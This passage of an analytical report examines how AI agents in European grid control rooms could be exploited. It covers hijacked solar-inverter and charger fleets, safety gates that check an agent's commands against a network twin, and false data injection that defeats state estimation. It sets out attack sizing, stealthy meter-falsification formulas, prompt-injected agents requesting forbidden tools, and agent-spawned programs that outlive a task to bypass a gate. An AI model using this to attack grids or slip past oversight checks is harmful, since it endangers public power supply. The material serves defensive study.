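| Power reserves | Replace lost generation | Yes, if it may schedule or activate them |
| Voltage control | Keeps voltage within limits | Yes, if it may change voltage settings or switch reactors |
| Protection relays | Disconnect equipment in danger | Normally not, unless it can change their settings |
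| Automatic load disconnection | Cuts off some customers to stop a fall in frequency | Normally not, because it runs on local relays |
| Restoration plans | Restart the grid after a blackout | Only in part, because power stations and staff carry them out |

An agent doing ordinary control-room work would have access to the first safeguards in the table. It could use up spare capacity or reserves using only commands it is allowed to send. The relays would still act, but each relay protects its own piece of equipment, regardless of how disconnecting that equipment affects the rest of the grid.

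In Albustami and Taha's simulations, a total of 32 plants disconnected because of high voltage during the worst event on each of three test networks. With the overvoltage relays switched off, the voltage would have passed the limit at only five plants. The other 27 disconnected because earlier disconnections had raised the voltage. Switching the relays off would expose the five plants to damage. A better remedy was to let plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage, which reduced the disconnections from 32 to three.

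Permission to change relay settings is therefore risky, because equipment may burn if the limits are too high, and healthy plants disconnect during a minor disturbance and spread it if the limits are too low. At some Spanish plants, the limits were lower than the rules required, and some relays acted without the short delay that would have let a brief voltage spike pass. These were errors, but an agent with access to the settings of many plants could create the same weakness on purpose.

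Automatic load disconnection also works only against the danger it was designed for. In 2006 it stopped the fall in frequency and prevented a complete blackout in western Europe. In 2025 it operated correctly in Spain and Portugal but could not stop the collapse, and Bialek argues that it made matters worse. The disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power, and without their demand the lines carried less load, so the voltage rose again. The expert panel recommends redesigning these defences to cope with fast voltage changes.

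Restoring power after a cascade depends on working phones, trained staff and power stations that start when needed. Voice communication failures at generators and distribution system operators slowed the recovery in 2025. Spain's competition regulator has since warned that the country's restoration process has never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*). A control room that relies on an AI agent would also need to practise restarting the grid without it, because the agent might be compromised or have no power.

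## Could hijacked solar inverters, batteries and chargers black out a region?

Hijacked devices could probably black out a region, but an attacker would need control of several gigawatts at the right moment, or a grid that was already weak. Grid operators in continental Europe plan for a sudden imbalance of 3 GW. A single solar roof or car charger is too small to matter, but one company's servers can control hundreds of thousands of them, and several inverter manufacturers have each shipped more than 10 GW of equipment to Europe. Nobody is known to have caused a blackout this way. The evidence comes from security researchers who found flaws in the devices and from engineers who simulated the effects of exploiting those flaws.

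### How one company can command so many devices

A rooftop inverter usually connects to the internet through the household's router. It sends readings to the manufacturer's server and receives settings and software updates. The router's firewall lets the replies through because the connection started inside the home. The installer's portal, the owner's app and an aggregator's software generally work through the same server. SolarPower Europe's *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade association, points out that the manufacturer therefore decides what everyone else can do with the inverter.

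In plants below 1 MW, manufacturers can typically access the inverter directly to change settings, install new software and switch it on or off. Above 1 MW, they usually lose direct access once the plant is running, and commands pass through the plant operator's control system. Aggregators can often control plants of both sizes. Smart-home services may also receive full control of a household's system, even if they only need to know when the sun is shining.

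An AI agent at a manufacturer or aggregator would probably have a tool for commanding devices in groups, since adjusting 400,000 chargers one at a time would be impractical. An attacker who deceived the agent would need it to send only one bad command. Conventional software can send the same command, but an agent might also read customers' messages, installers' reports and requests from grid operators, and an attacker could plant instructions in any of them. The agent would also have data on which devices were online and how much power each was using, which an attacker would otherwise have to find out. These points are inferences, because none of the publicised AI tools in European grids belongs to an aggregator.

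Intruders have already broken into companies that hold this kind of access. In March 2022 attackers entered the office network of Nordex, a German wind turbine manufacturer, and in April others attacked the maintenance company Deutsche Windtechnik. Both companies immediately cut their remote connections to the wind farms, and the turbines kept running because other companies operated them. An aggregator might find it harder to disconnect its devices, because they could be supplying reserves that the grid needs.

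### How much capacity can each manufacturer reach?

DNV estimated each manufacturer's reach by assuming that the company could remotely control, or send updates to, 70% of what it had shipped to Europe between 2015 and 2023. Total shipments in that period were about 350 GW.

| Manufacturer | Shipped to Europe, 2015–2023 | 70% of shipments |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 GW | 80 GW |
| Sungrow | 54 GW | 38 GW |
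| SMA | 30 GW | 21 GW |
| SolarEdge | 25 GW | 18 GW |
| GoodWe | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| Fronius | 17 GW | 12 GW |
| Growatt | 13 GW | 9 GW |

SolarPower Europe counts seven manufacturers above 10 GW, although the rounded shipments in the table show only six. The 70% may be too high for large solar farms, which manufacturers usually cannot reach directly. These farms made up about 35% of Europe's solar capacity in 2024. If Huawei's sales followed the same split, it could reach about 52 GW on rooftops. For smaller systems, the 70% may be too low, because DNV thinks that over 90% of them are online. The data also leave out everything shipped since 2023, and Europe has recently been adding more than 60 GW of solar a year.

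Other estimates are higher. The solar manufacturers' association ESMC (2025) states that Huawei and Sungrow alone control remote access to 168 GW, but this is the sum of their shipments and assumes that every inverter is reachable. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *How China could crash Europe's energy grid* puts Chinese companies' share at more than 220 GW, close to the 226 GW that Chinese manufacturers shipped in DNV's data. These figures measure equipment sold, which is an upper limit on what the companies could switch off. Even the most cautious estimate for Huawei is many times 3 GW.

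Figures for batteries and chargers are much less reliable. *Securing the Smart Grid*, a blog post by the technology company Atos, puts aggregators' pools of devices at more than 10 GW but gives no source. The total will grow. The European Commission expects digital tools to make around 230 GW of flexible capacity available by 2030, from batteries, heat pumps, electric cars and other controllable demand.

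### What security researchers found in the inverters

The idea of attacking Europe's grid through solar panels became widely known in 2017, when the Dutch security researcher Willem Westerhof published the Horus scenario. He had tested inverters from the German manufacturer SMA, including two models connected to 161 solar panels. SecurityWeek's *Solar Panel Flaws Put Power Grids at Risk* reports that he found 21 flaws, from minor information leaks to critical weaknesses. Westerhof writes in *How an intern hacked the power grid* (2018) that some of these flaws let an outsider start and stop an inverter's output without a valid login.

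Westerhof based the argument on statistics about solar output and a comparison with the solar eclipse of 2015, not on a simulation of the grid. European grid operators coped with a large drop in solar power during the eclipse, but they had prepared for it, and it came in the morning and lasted two to three hours. An attack could come without warning at midday and take about a minute. Westerhof assumed that an attack would affect half of all solar installations and that SMA's products were typical of the market.

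SMA replied that Westerhof had greatly exaggerated the danger. It said that only some models had the flaws, that home inverters normally sat behind a firewall, and that the vulnerable models were a small fraction of the 17 GW of inverters it had ever sold to households worldwide. SMA was right that flaws in a few models would not let an attacker control half of Europe's solar power. But a household firewall does not protect against commands from the manufacturer's own server, where later researchers found many of the problems.

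*SUN:DOWN*, a March 2025 report by the American security company Forescout, examined products from six of the world's ten largest solar suppliers. It found 46 new vulnerabilities in products from three of them, Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. Some were in the inverters' communication modules and others in phone apps or cloud services. Several cloud services did not check whether users were entitled to the account or device they asked for. Another flaw could have let an outsider run programs on a manufacturer's web portal. The manufacturers have since fixed the flaws.

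Forescout also catalogued 93 older vulnerabilities in products from 34 suppliers. Monitoring devices accounted for 38% of them, cloud services for 25% and inverters for only 15%. Securing the inverters alone would therefore leave most of these vulnerabilities in place.

Forescout's researchers found real flaws and described ways to take over a whole fleet of inverters, but they did not carry out such a takeover or test how a grid would respond. SecurityWeek quotes Forescout as saying "we can hypothesize" that someone who controlled enough inverters could destabilise a grid.

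In a 2025 talk, *Horus Scenario 2.0*, Westerhof concluded that the situation had mostly got worse. Atos describes one of the newer findings, a set of third-party credentials that would have given access to more than 250,000 connected plants, which would total 2 GW if each produced 8 kW. DNV's inspections suggest that attackers may not need new flaws, because default passwords are very common in solar plants of every size. They were also very common among the supermarket fridges that attackers warmed in 2026.

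### How fast would the frequency fall?

Adding 3 GW of demand would take roughly 430,000 car chargers at 7 kW each. About 300,000 home batteries would have the same effect, because a battery that switches from supplying 5 kW to charging at 5 kW changes the balance by 10 kW.

The frequency starts to fall at a rate that depends on the energy stored in the rotating machines:

rate = ΔP × 50 / (2E)

Here ΔP is the sudden imbalance in gigawatts, 50 is the normal frequency in hertz, and E is the stored energy in gigawatt-seconds (GWs). E changes from hour to hour, depending on which power stations are running. For example, if each running machine stored five seconds' worth of its full output, continental Europe would have 1,500 GWs with 300 GW of machines running. Ireland, which has its own alternating-current system, would have 25 GWs with 5 GW running.

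| Case | Assumed stored energy | Sudden imbalance | Initial rate | Time to fall by 1 Hz at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | 1,500 GWs | 3 GW | 0.05 Hz per second | 20 seconds |
| Continental Europe, half as many machines | 750 GWs | 3 GW | 0.1 Hz per second | 10 seconds |
| Ireland | 25 GWs | 0.5 GW | 0.5 Hz per second | 2 seconds |

In the Irish case, about 71,000 hijacked chargers would make the grid frequency fall ten times as fast as 430,000 would on the continent. A small grid is therefore a much easier target, although it also has fewer devices to hijack.

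The frequency would not keep falling at these rates, because reserves start to act within seconds. On the continent, containment reserves must respond in full within 30 seconds, and restoration reserves follow within minutes. If the frequency still drops to 49 Hz, automatic devices begin to disconnect customers. European standards require inverters to disconnect below 47.5 Hz or above 51.5 Hz, and disconnecting them at the lower limit would remove still more generation. A 30-second response would be far too slow in the Irish example, so a small grid needs reserves that act in a second or two.

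A real event in 2023 suggests that the continental grid copes well with losses of this size. Two French nuclear reactors disconnected at the same moment, removing 2.66 GW of generation, and the frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz.

### How many gigawatts would be enough?

Estimates of how much hijacked capacity it would take to destabilise the continental European grid range from 4 to 10 GW. Westerhof later settled on about 4 GW. Forescout cites earlier research that found 4.5 GW would be needed for the grid's frequency to reach 49 Hz. Experts in DW's *How hackers could take down Europe's power supply* (2025) thought it would take 6 to 10 GW to have a serious effect.

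Part of the disagreement may come from different assumptions about demand. When the frequency falls, many motors slow down and use less power. Suppose total demand falls by 1% for each hertz, and the reserves cover exactly 3 GW. The imbalance that would bring the frequency down to 49 Hz is then

3 GW + 1% of total demand

This gives 4.5 GW when Europe is using 150 GW, as it might on a quiet night, and 6 GW when it is using 300 GW. The calculation leaves out any deeper dip in the first few seconds, before the reserves have fully responded, and any extra help from power stations that are not paid to provide reserves. For the French loss in 2023, with demand at 300 GW, the same assumptions predict a fall to 49.85 Hz, slightly lower than the frequency actually fell.

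Forescout notes that 4.5 GW is less than 2% of Europe's roughly 270 GW of solar capacity, but controlling that share would be enough only if the panels were at full power. At 40% of full power, an attacker would need about 4% of them, and at night hijacked panels would be useless. Chargers and batteries would be better targets on quiet nights, when the imbalance an attacker needs to create is smallest.

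A drop to 49 Hz also doesn't necessarily cause a blackout. When western Europe's frequency fell to about that level in 2006, disconnecting some customers kept the rest of the grid running.

### The dispute over hijacked appliances

Researchers have argued since 2018 about whether manipulated demand could cause a full blackout. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated what would happen if an attacker who already controlled many internet-connected air conditioners, water heaters and ovens switched them all on together. The attacker needed no knowledge of the grid and could try again until something failed.

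In a small model of an American grid, a 30% rise in demand made every generator disconnect. That rise took about 90,000 air conditioners, or 90 MW, so the model grid used only about 300 MW beforehand. A 30% rise in continental Europe would take tens of gigawatts.

The second result was more alarming. In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a 1% rise in demand overloaded some lines, and the failures spread until 263 lines were out and 86% of demand was unmet. The attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners, a number equal to 1.5% of Polish households. Soltan and colleagues also showed that raising demand in one area and lowering it in another could overload the lines between them. Total demand would hardly change, so operators would get little warning from the grid's frequency.

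The Polish result probably overstates the danger. The extra demand was about 210 MW, less than many single power stations produce, and a grid that meets the N-1 criterion should survive losing any one of them. The modelled grid probably collapsed after such a small change because it was already close to its limits.

Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that the earlier simulations had left out much of the grid's protection. They built a tool that simulates cascading failures step by step, including the response of protective equipment, and applied it to a large North American transmission system. Automatic disconnection of customers prevented a general blackout in most cases. *Analysis of IoT-Based Load Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2020) notes that an attack could still split the grid into parts or force it to cut off some customers.

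The reply is convincing for appliances, because disconnecting a local line also switches off the hijacked air conditioners on it, which removes part of the attack. The same defence works less well against hijacked solar panels, because at midday a neighbourhood with many panels may be sending power into the grid, and disconnecting it would make a shortage worse.

Later studies questioned whether Huang and colleagues had tested a clever enough attacker. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) points out that Huang's team tried only a few levels of demand and a few scenarios, such as hijacked devices spread evenly across the grid. In *MaDIoT 2.0*, Shekari, Cardenas (who had also co-written Huang's more reassuring paper) and Beyah gave the attacker knowledge of the grid and its current condition, and found that protection was then a less reliable defence.

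An attacker could also keep changing demand after the first attack. The 2020 analysis describes attacks that switch devices on and off in response to the grid's frequency, so that each change makes the swings larger. Such an attack might need less power than a single large change in demand, but the devices would have to react quickly and at the same time, so commands that took a minute to pass through a vendor's cloud would be too slow.

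An AI agent could make an informed attack easier. To schedule an aggregator's devices, the agent would need to know where they are and which local networks have room for more load. An intruder who controlled the agent would get much of the knowledge that the attacker in *MaDIoT 2.0* has and the one in *BlackIoT* lacks.

### What simulations of the European grid found

Research on Europe began with smaller devices. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) mentions an earlier study of how the European grid's frequency would respond if someone remotely activated computer processors, hard disks, screens and printers. DNV's simulations for SolarPower Europe are more relevant to the present danger because they cover solar inverters and use the grid operators' models.

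DNV ran two kinds of simulation. The first used ENTSO-E's long-term planning model, which represents the transmission grid expected in 2030. DNV simulated a sudden change of several gigawatts in one region's solar output to see which lines became overloaded and where the voltage left its limits. The second used ENTSO-E's 2024 model of continental Europe to see how the frequency would react.

The grid proved "quite resilient" to sudden losses of generation, but DNV was more worried about voltage. An inverter can absorb or supply reactive power, and a remote command can change which it does. If inverters producing 1 GW at a power factor of 0.95 switched from absorbing reactive power to supplying it, the change would be

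2 × 1,000 × tan(arccos 0.95) ≈ 660 MVAr

The disconnection near Granada that started the collapse of the Spanish grid in April 2025 removed only about 165 MVAr of reactive power absorption. The hijacked inverters would still produce 1 GW throughout, so neither the 3 GW reserve nor the frequency would help. DNV concluded that rapid voltage swings could trip the protection of larger power stations nearby and start a cascade, but could not say how far existing voltage controls would limit the swings.

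The comparison with Granada is limited because the transformer there connected large plants to the transmission grid. Rooftop inverters are spread over local networks, and much of their effect on voltage would stay there. The Spanish grid was also already short of voltage control that day. Even so, an attack is more likely to black out a region by disturbing voltage than by disturbing frequency, because voltage control can fail in one area while the rest of the continent has plenty of power.

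The report's main claim, that a targeted compromise of 3 GW could have "significant implications" for Europe's grid, is hard to judge because DNV considers the scenarios and detailed results too sensitive to publish. The French loss in 2023 was nearly as large and did little harm, so location and voltage probably matter more than the amount of power. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) gives a similarly broad range of possible effects, from local disruption to lengthy blackouts.

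### What would an attacker need?

Someone inside a large manufacturer's cloud could plausibly control enough megawatts to black out a region. DNV rates deliberate misuse of a manufacturer's access as high risk, with the highest scores for impact and ease and the lowest for likelihood. The likelihood score is low because the scenario involves a government acting with the manufacturer's cooperation. An outside attacker would have to break in and stay unnoticed. If that attacker compromised an AI agent with authority over the whole fleet of devices, they would have nearly as much control as the manufacturer.

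The devices would also have to act at almost the same time. If 3 GW of chargers switched on over ten minutes, demand would rise by 5 MW per second, which would leave time for restoration reserves to respond and for someone to notice. Many devices contact their server only at intervals, so a command might spread slowly even if nobody planned that as a defence. A malicious software update could get round the delay by making the devices wait until the same set time.

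Timing would matter as much as size. An attack through solar panels needs sunshine, and one through chargers needs cars that are plugged in and not fully charged. The grid also has to be vulnerable at that hour, because few large machines are running, a line is out for repair, or voltage control is limited. An attacker who chose a random evening would most likely cause a disturbance that the reserves could absorb. An attack using several times 3 GW would probably trigger automatic disconnection of customers, but it would cause a blackout only if that defence failed or the voltage collapsed first. In Ireland, or in a region with weak links to its neighbours, a few hundred megawatts could force disconnections.

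The attacker could still fail if the devices limited what a remote command can do. A charger might wait a random few minutes before acting on a command, or an inverter might limit how quickly its output or reactive power can change. These limits would work whether the attacker had stolen a password or deceived an AI agent. However, DNV warns that malicious inverter software could disable protective functions, so a limit that the manufacturer can change by remote update offers little protection against someone who controls the manufacturer's cloud.

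## Can a check outside the agent stop a dangerous command?

A check outside the agent can stop a dangerous command if every command has to pass through it and its data about the grid is correct. This kind of software, called a safety gate, checks only what a command would do, so it can work without detecting whether someone has deceived the agent. In a simulation from August 2026, a gate blocked all 421 unsafe commands produced in 500 attack trials. When the real line ratings were 20% lower than the ones in its records, it let through about 30% of unsafe commands.

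### How a safety gate works

The agent has no passwords for the equipment. It gives the gate a proposal in a fixed format, such as "open line 7" or "set generator 3 to 150 MW". TwinGridShield, the gate that Rafy built, accepts four commands: change a generator's output, open a line, disconnect a share of the demand at one point, or do nothing. It rejects proposals that are incomplete, name nonexistent equipment or give a number out of range.

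The gate then applies the command to a network twin and calculates the state that would follow. It releases the command only if all of these conditions hold:

- The network stays in one piece and the calculation has a solution.
- No line carries more than its rating.
- Every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output.
- The disconnected demand stays within a fixed budget, with a separate budget for critical customers.

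In symbols, the gate computes

G(x, a) = 1 if a is well formed and f̂(x, a) ∈ S, and 0 otherwise

where x is the estimated state of the grid, a is the proposed command, f̂ is the twin's prediction and S is the set of states that meet every condition. If G is 0, the equipment receives nothing. The gate lists the broken limits and refers the case to a person or to a separately certified controller.

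Engineers already check voltages, line flows and their input assumptions by hand before they use a simulation's results in operation, according to *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026). A gate makes part of that check compulsory for every command.

### The same command, refused and approved

Suppose two identical parallel lines bring 120 MW to a town. Each carries 60 MW and is rated for 100 MW. The agent receives a forged work order to open one of them and proposes the command.

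TwinGridShield predicts flows with a simplified calculation known as DC power flow. The flow on a line is

f = b · (θ₁ − θ₂)

where b depends on the line's electrical properties, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. With both lines in service, 2b · (θ₁ − θ₂) = 120 MW, so each carries 60 MW. With one line open, the town still needs 120 MW, so the angle difference doubles and the other line carries all of it. This exceeds 100 MW, and the gate refuses. It would also refuse if the work order were genuine or if the agent had simply made a mistake.

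Now suppose the twin's records give the rating as 130 MW, perhaps because someone entered the winter value, which is higher because cold air cools the line. The gate again predicts a flow of 120 MW, which is below 130 MW, so it releases the command. The predicted flow is correct, but the line is now carrying 20% more than its real rating. If nobody intervenes, the line may fail, which would cut off the town's supply.

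A margin that allowed only 90% of the recorded rating would have lowered the gate's limit to 117 MW and blocked the command. But when the records are correct, the same margin would block a harmless command that leaves a line at 95% of its rating. Rafy regards this trade-off as a matter of operating policy.

### The TwinGridShield experiment

Rafy tested the gate on a standard test network with 14 nodes and five generators. A program that chose at random, not a language model, issued the commands. In 500 trials that represented an attack, the program was set to choose an unsafe command with a probability of 84%, and it chose one 421 times. In 500 normal trials, the probability was 6%, and it chose one 40 times. Rafy then ran the same commands through four different checks.

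| Check | Unsafe commands released under attack | Unsafe commands released without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 421 of 421 | 40 of 40 |
| Format check | 421 of 421 | 40 of 40 |
| Text filter | 210 of 421 | 40 of 40 |
| TwinGridShield | 0 of 421 | 0 of 40 |

The format check stopped nothing because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter blocked proposals that came with recognisable attack phrases. It missed disguised wording and instructions hidden in a retrieved procedure, and it could not catch the 40 unsafe commands that involved no attack. This filter knew only four phrases, and a better one would block more attacks. Filters can also help to stop an agent from leaking confidential data, which a gate can't do, so it makes sense to use both.

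The figure of 421 does not show how often a real agent would obey an attacker, since Rafy chose that probability in advance. The zero shows only that the software follows its own rule. The gate and the scoring used the same model, measurements and limits, so the gate had to refuse every command that the scoring counted as unsafe.

In a second, more informative test, the gate's information was wrong. Rafy either changed the real demand at each point by a random amount or made every real line rating lower than the recorded one.

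| Size of the error | Unsafe commands accepted with wrong demand | Unsafe commands accepted with overstated ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in demand did less damage because some were too high and others too low, so they partly cancelled out. The errors in the ratings all made the grid look stronger than it was.

The 30% might be lower on a network with more spare capacity. Rafy generally set each line's rating at 135% of its normal flow, so cutting the rating by 20% left it only 8% above normal flow. But an attacker who knew which ratings were wrong could target those lines, and the gate would approve a larger share of the unsafe commands.

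### Wrong limits in real grids

Errors of this size occur in practice. In November 2006, E.ON Netz and RWE had different limits for the line whose failure split the European grid. According to UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, E.ON Netz accepted up to 2,550 amperes for an hour at its end, while the maximum at RWE's end was 1,995 amperes, 22% less. RWE said it had shared its protection settings, most recently in September 2003. A gate that used E.ON's figure would have been off by slightly more than the worst case in Rafy's test.

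A more recent blackout exposed several faults in grid models. On 21 June 2024, Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Croatia and Montenegro lost power fully or partly. ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024* (2025) describes how two 400-kilovolt lines short-circuited 12 minutes apart because trees had grown too close to them. After the first failure, the grid could no longer withstand the second. Grid operators ran automatic checks every 15 minutes, but these did not reveal the danger because they covered too little of the neighbouring networks. The method of calculation could detect it only if the model included the right part of the network. When investigators later simulated both failures, they found that a third line would carry 15 to 20% more than its limit.

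The models that the operators shared also overstated the limits of two lines that failed later in the cascade. One line had a limit of 660 amperes in operation but 720 in the models, and the other had 720 in operation but 790 to 800 in the models. The real limits were 8 to 10% lower than the recorded ones, and an error of that size would let through roughly 10 to 17% of unsafe commands in Rafy's test. The models were also out of date and showed a power station producing 170 MW when it was out of operation. ENTSO-E does not count the wrong limits among the main causes of the blackout, and correcting the outdated entries would have made little difference to the results.

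### What the twin leaves out

The Balkan grid finally failed because its voltage collapsed. The shared models had predicted voltages much higher than the real ones, and the regional centres that check the grid's security did not use voltage limits. TwinGridShield has a similar gap. It uses DC power flow, which ignores voltage and reactive power, so it also could not have recognised the high voltages that blacked out Spain and Portugal in 2025.

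TwinGridShield also checks only the state immediately after a command, not whether the grid could keep working after another failure. In the earlier example of a city with three lines, this gate would let the agent shut down the local power station, which would use up the city's safety margin. To prevent that, a gate would have to simulate the loss of each important line and power station after every proposed command. The two lines that supply the town in the example above would fail this test even before the agent proposed a command.

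Several commands can cause trouble together that none would cause alone. Suppose a line has 40 MW to spare, and two agents each propose a change that would add 30 MW to it. If the gate checks both against the same snapshot of the grid, it releases both, and the line ends up 20 MW over its rating. To prevent this, the gate would have to handle commands one at a time and include the effect of those it has already released. Rafy tested only single commands.

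Some dangers don't appear in a power-flow calculation. Switching on a line while a crew is repairing it may not break any electrical limit. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots and other autonomous machines, describes a separate layer of operational rules for matters such as restricted areas and human work. A change to a protection relay's settings would also look harmless in the twin. The simplest safeguard is to leave such commands out of the list the gate accepts.

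### The rules in the Greek control-room assistant

The Greek assistant, published in September 2026, relies on a different kind of gate. Mylonas and colleagues placed a layer of software between the language model and a twin of the Greek transmission network. It enforces four rules:

1. The model can use only the tools on an approved list.
2. It can take only a limited number of steps per request, normally five.
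3. Certain actions need an operator's approval.
4. Every number that the layer presents as a result must come from the twin's services or from the validated request.

The researchers wrote 118 tasks. Most were ordinary requests or requests with a fault, such as missing data. Fourteen were attacks, including instructions hidden in equipment descriptions, false claims of authority and attempts to reuse an old approval. They ran every task three times on each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs. They checked the system's logs rather than relying on the models' reports, and found no rule violations.

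In a separate series of 590 runs with one of the models, attacks led the model to request forbidden tools 15 times, and the layer blocked every request. Without the layer, the unapproved actions mentioned earlier occurred in all 45 runs, and the twin's results supported the numbers in only 39% of the same model's answers.

Of the three actions that needed approval, one simulated the loss of a line and two started forecasts. None operated a circuit breaker, even in the model. The test program also approved the proposals in place of a human operator. The study therefore shows that an action waits for approval, but it did not test whether a person would notice a bad proposal.

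It also does not show that an approved action is wise. In the 590 runs, the model chose the wrong tool or the wrong inputs in 11 of 310 routine tasks, for example by fetching a generation forecast when the operator had asked for demand. In three other runs, it asked for approval to simulate the loss of one line when the request named two. The model broke no rule in any of these cases.

If the Greek layer controlled real switches in the town example, it would need an operator's approval to open the line, and an operator who believed the forged work order might give it. TwinGridShield would block the command without consulting an operator. However, it would allow any command that keeps the grid within its limits, including one that disconnects some customers for no reason, as long as the total stays within budget. A control room could use both gates, so that an operator sees only proposals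 that have passed the twin's check.

The Greek study is also a fairer test of format checks than Rafy's experiment, in which all the commands were well formed. With the format check switched off, 18 of 36 faulty requests reached execution. Such checks help against impossible dates and unknown equipment, but not against a valid command with bad consequences.

Neither check adds much delay. TwinGridShield typically took 0.18 milliseconds on its small network. The check in the Greek study took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, while the language model took almost two seconds. Simulating many possible failures on a large grid would take longer than either check.

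### What the guarantee assumes

Rafy proves that no released command can take the grid outside its safe states if three conditions hold: every command passes through the gate, the equipment obeys only commands the gate has released, and the twin predicts the result exactly. These conditions are hard to meet, but the proof itself is short. The gate releases a command only if the predicted state is safe, so if the prediction is exact, the real state is safe too.

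The first two rule out any route around the gate. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 ways in which the software around a language model can act on other systems. By its analysis, five of these escape every check placed outside the computer's operating system. For example, an agent allowed to run scripts might start a program that keeps running after the approved task ends. If that program could reach a substation directly, it could open a line hours later without the command passing through the gate. A monitor inside the operating system would detect almost all activity, but it does not read the content of messages, so it might not identify which circuit breaker a command would open.

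A safer design makes the equipment reject any command that the gate has not released. This would also stop an intruder who had stolen the agent's credentials from sending commands directly. A gate that the agent can choose not to use offers no such protection. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026), two language models used an optional gate in 93% and 100% of test sessions, but an intruder would have no reason to use it.

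The gate must also be secure. Mylonas and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot alter their layer. Someone who could edit the ratings in a gate's records could deliberately change 100 MW to 130 MW, and the gate would approve the same overload it approved after the honest mistake. The agent should therefore not have permission to change the gate's software, limits or network model.

An exact prediction also requires accurate measurements. If an attacker makes the meters on the town's two lines show 45 MW each instead of 60 MW, the gate predicts that the remaining line will carry 90 MW and releases the command. The agent would not detect the error either if it relied on the same meters.

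## What if the agent and its safety check are deceived by the same false data?

A safety gate gives little protection if it relies on the same false measurements as the AI agent. In a simulated local network, an attacker who falsified data from solar systems got an ordinary gate to approve 95% of unsafe requests. A gate that also read customers' smart meters, which the attacker could not alter, approved 3.1%. Later attacks designed for that second gate succeeded considerably more often. This evidence comes from calculations and simulations, apart from a few tests on real control software.

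### How a control room finds bad measurements

State estimation software infers the network's condition from meter readings. Grid operators install more meters than they strictly need, and the software uses the extra readings to find faulty measurements.

Suppose a line carries 60 MW and has a meter at each end. If the line loses no power, the two meters should give the same reading. The software uses the average of the two readings as its estimate and calculates each reading's residual, which is its difference from that estimate.

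| Situation | Meter 1 | Meter 2 | Estimate | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both readings honest | 60.4 MW | 59.6 MW | 60.0 MW | ±0.4 MW |
| Attacker lowers one reading by 15 MW | 45.4 MW | 59.6 MW | 52.5 MW | ±7.1 MW |
| Attacker lowers both by 15 MW | 45.4 MW | 44.6 MW | 45.0 MW | ±0.4 MW |

Lowering only one reading produces large residuals and triggers an alarm, but lowering both leaves the residuals unchanged. Operators then see nothing wrong and believe the line has 15 MW more spare capacity than it does. Such coordinated changes are the most dangerous form of false data injection.

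The same thing can happen on a network of any size. In the simplified model that engineers often use, the readings are

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of readings, x describes the state of the network, H gives the readings that each state would produce, and e is the meters' errors. The software finds x̂, the state that fits the readings best, and raises an alarm if the overall size of z − Hx̂ exceeds a threshold. Engineers set the threshold so that ordinary meter errors rarely trigger it.

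Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can get past this test by adding a = Hc to the readings, for any false shift c in the state. The estimate becomes x̂ + c, and the residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

which is what it was before the attack. In the example, H is a column of two ones and c is −15 MW.

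### How difficult is the attack?

The attacker must know the network's layout and electrical properties, which grid operators usually keep secret, and must control the right meters. On a test network with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues could usually change one chosen value by falsifying the readings of 10 meters. An attacker who controlled a random set of meters would need a much larger share, roughly 30 to 70% on the larger networks.

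Real power flows are also more complicated than the simplified model. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) notes that this helps the grid operator, because an attacker would need the operator's exact estimate of the network's state to hide an attack perfectly, and would rarely have it.

False data can go undetected even when the attacker calculates it with a simplified model of the grid. In *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010) attacked real control-centre software that was running a simulated network. They targeted the reading for a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW. When they falsified only that reading, the software accepted an error of 20 MW but caught errors above 30 MW. When they changed seven readings from five substations together, it accepted an error of 150 MW, even though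 they had calculated the changes with the simplified model and the software used the full equations. It could no longer find a solution when the error reached 200 MW.

Local networks have fewer defences of this kind. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) show in *From Cycle Space to Cycle Manifold* that when the readings are line flows, the test's power to detect false data comes from loops in the network, because the flows around a loop have to be consistent with each other. Transmission grids have many loops, whereas local networks usually branch like a tree. Local networks also have few meters that report continuously, so the software fills the gaps with forecasts of customers' demand.

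Asking a person to approve each command does not solve the problem if that person sees the same false data. *Stealthy Deception Attacks Against SCADA Systems* (2017) describes a test in an electric company's lab in which researchers fooled the operator by replacing the control-room display with a false but consistent one.

### A test with a hidden true grid

In a November 2026 study, Xia examined what happens when an agent and a safety gate rely on the same corrupted evidence. Xia used a standard American test network with 123 connection points and added 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW.

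Around midday, solar power raises the voltage near the panels, so the grid operator limits how much each system may export. In every trial, two to five systems limited to at most a fifth of their available power request a higher limit. The request is safe if granting it keeps the voltage within 5% of normal everywhere on the network.

The simulation contains a "true" grid, which determines whether a request is really safe, and a separate network twin, which represents what the grid operator knows. The twin receives readings from a few of the operator's own sensors and from the solar systems, whose data arrive through a cloud service. For customers' demand, it has only forecasts, which are typically off by 30%. Xia generated 1,654 requests and sized them so that the highest voltage would be close to the limit. Safe requests brought it to between 104% and 104.95% of normal, and unsafe ones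 to between 105.05% and 106.5%.

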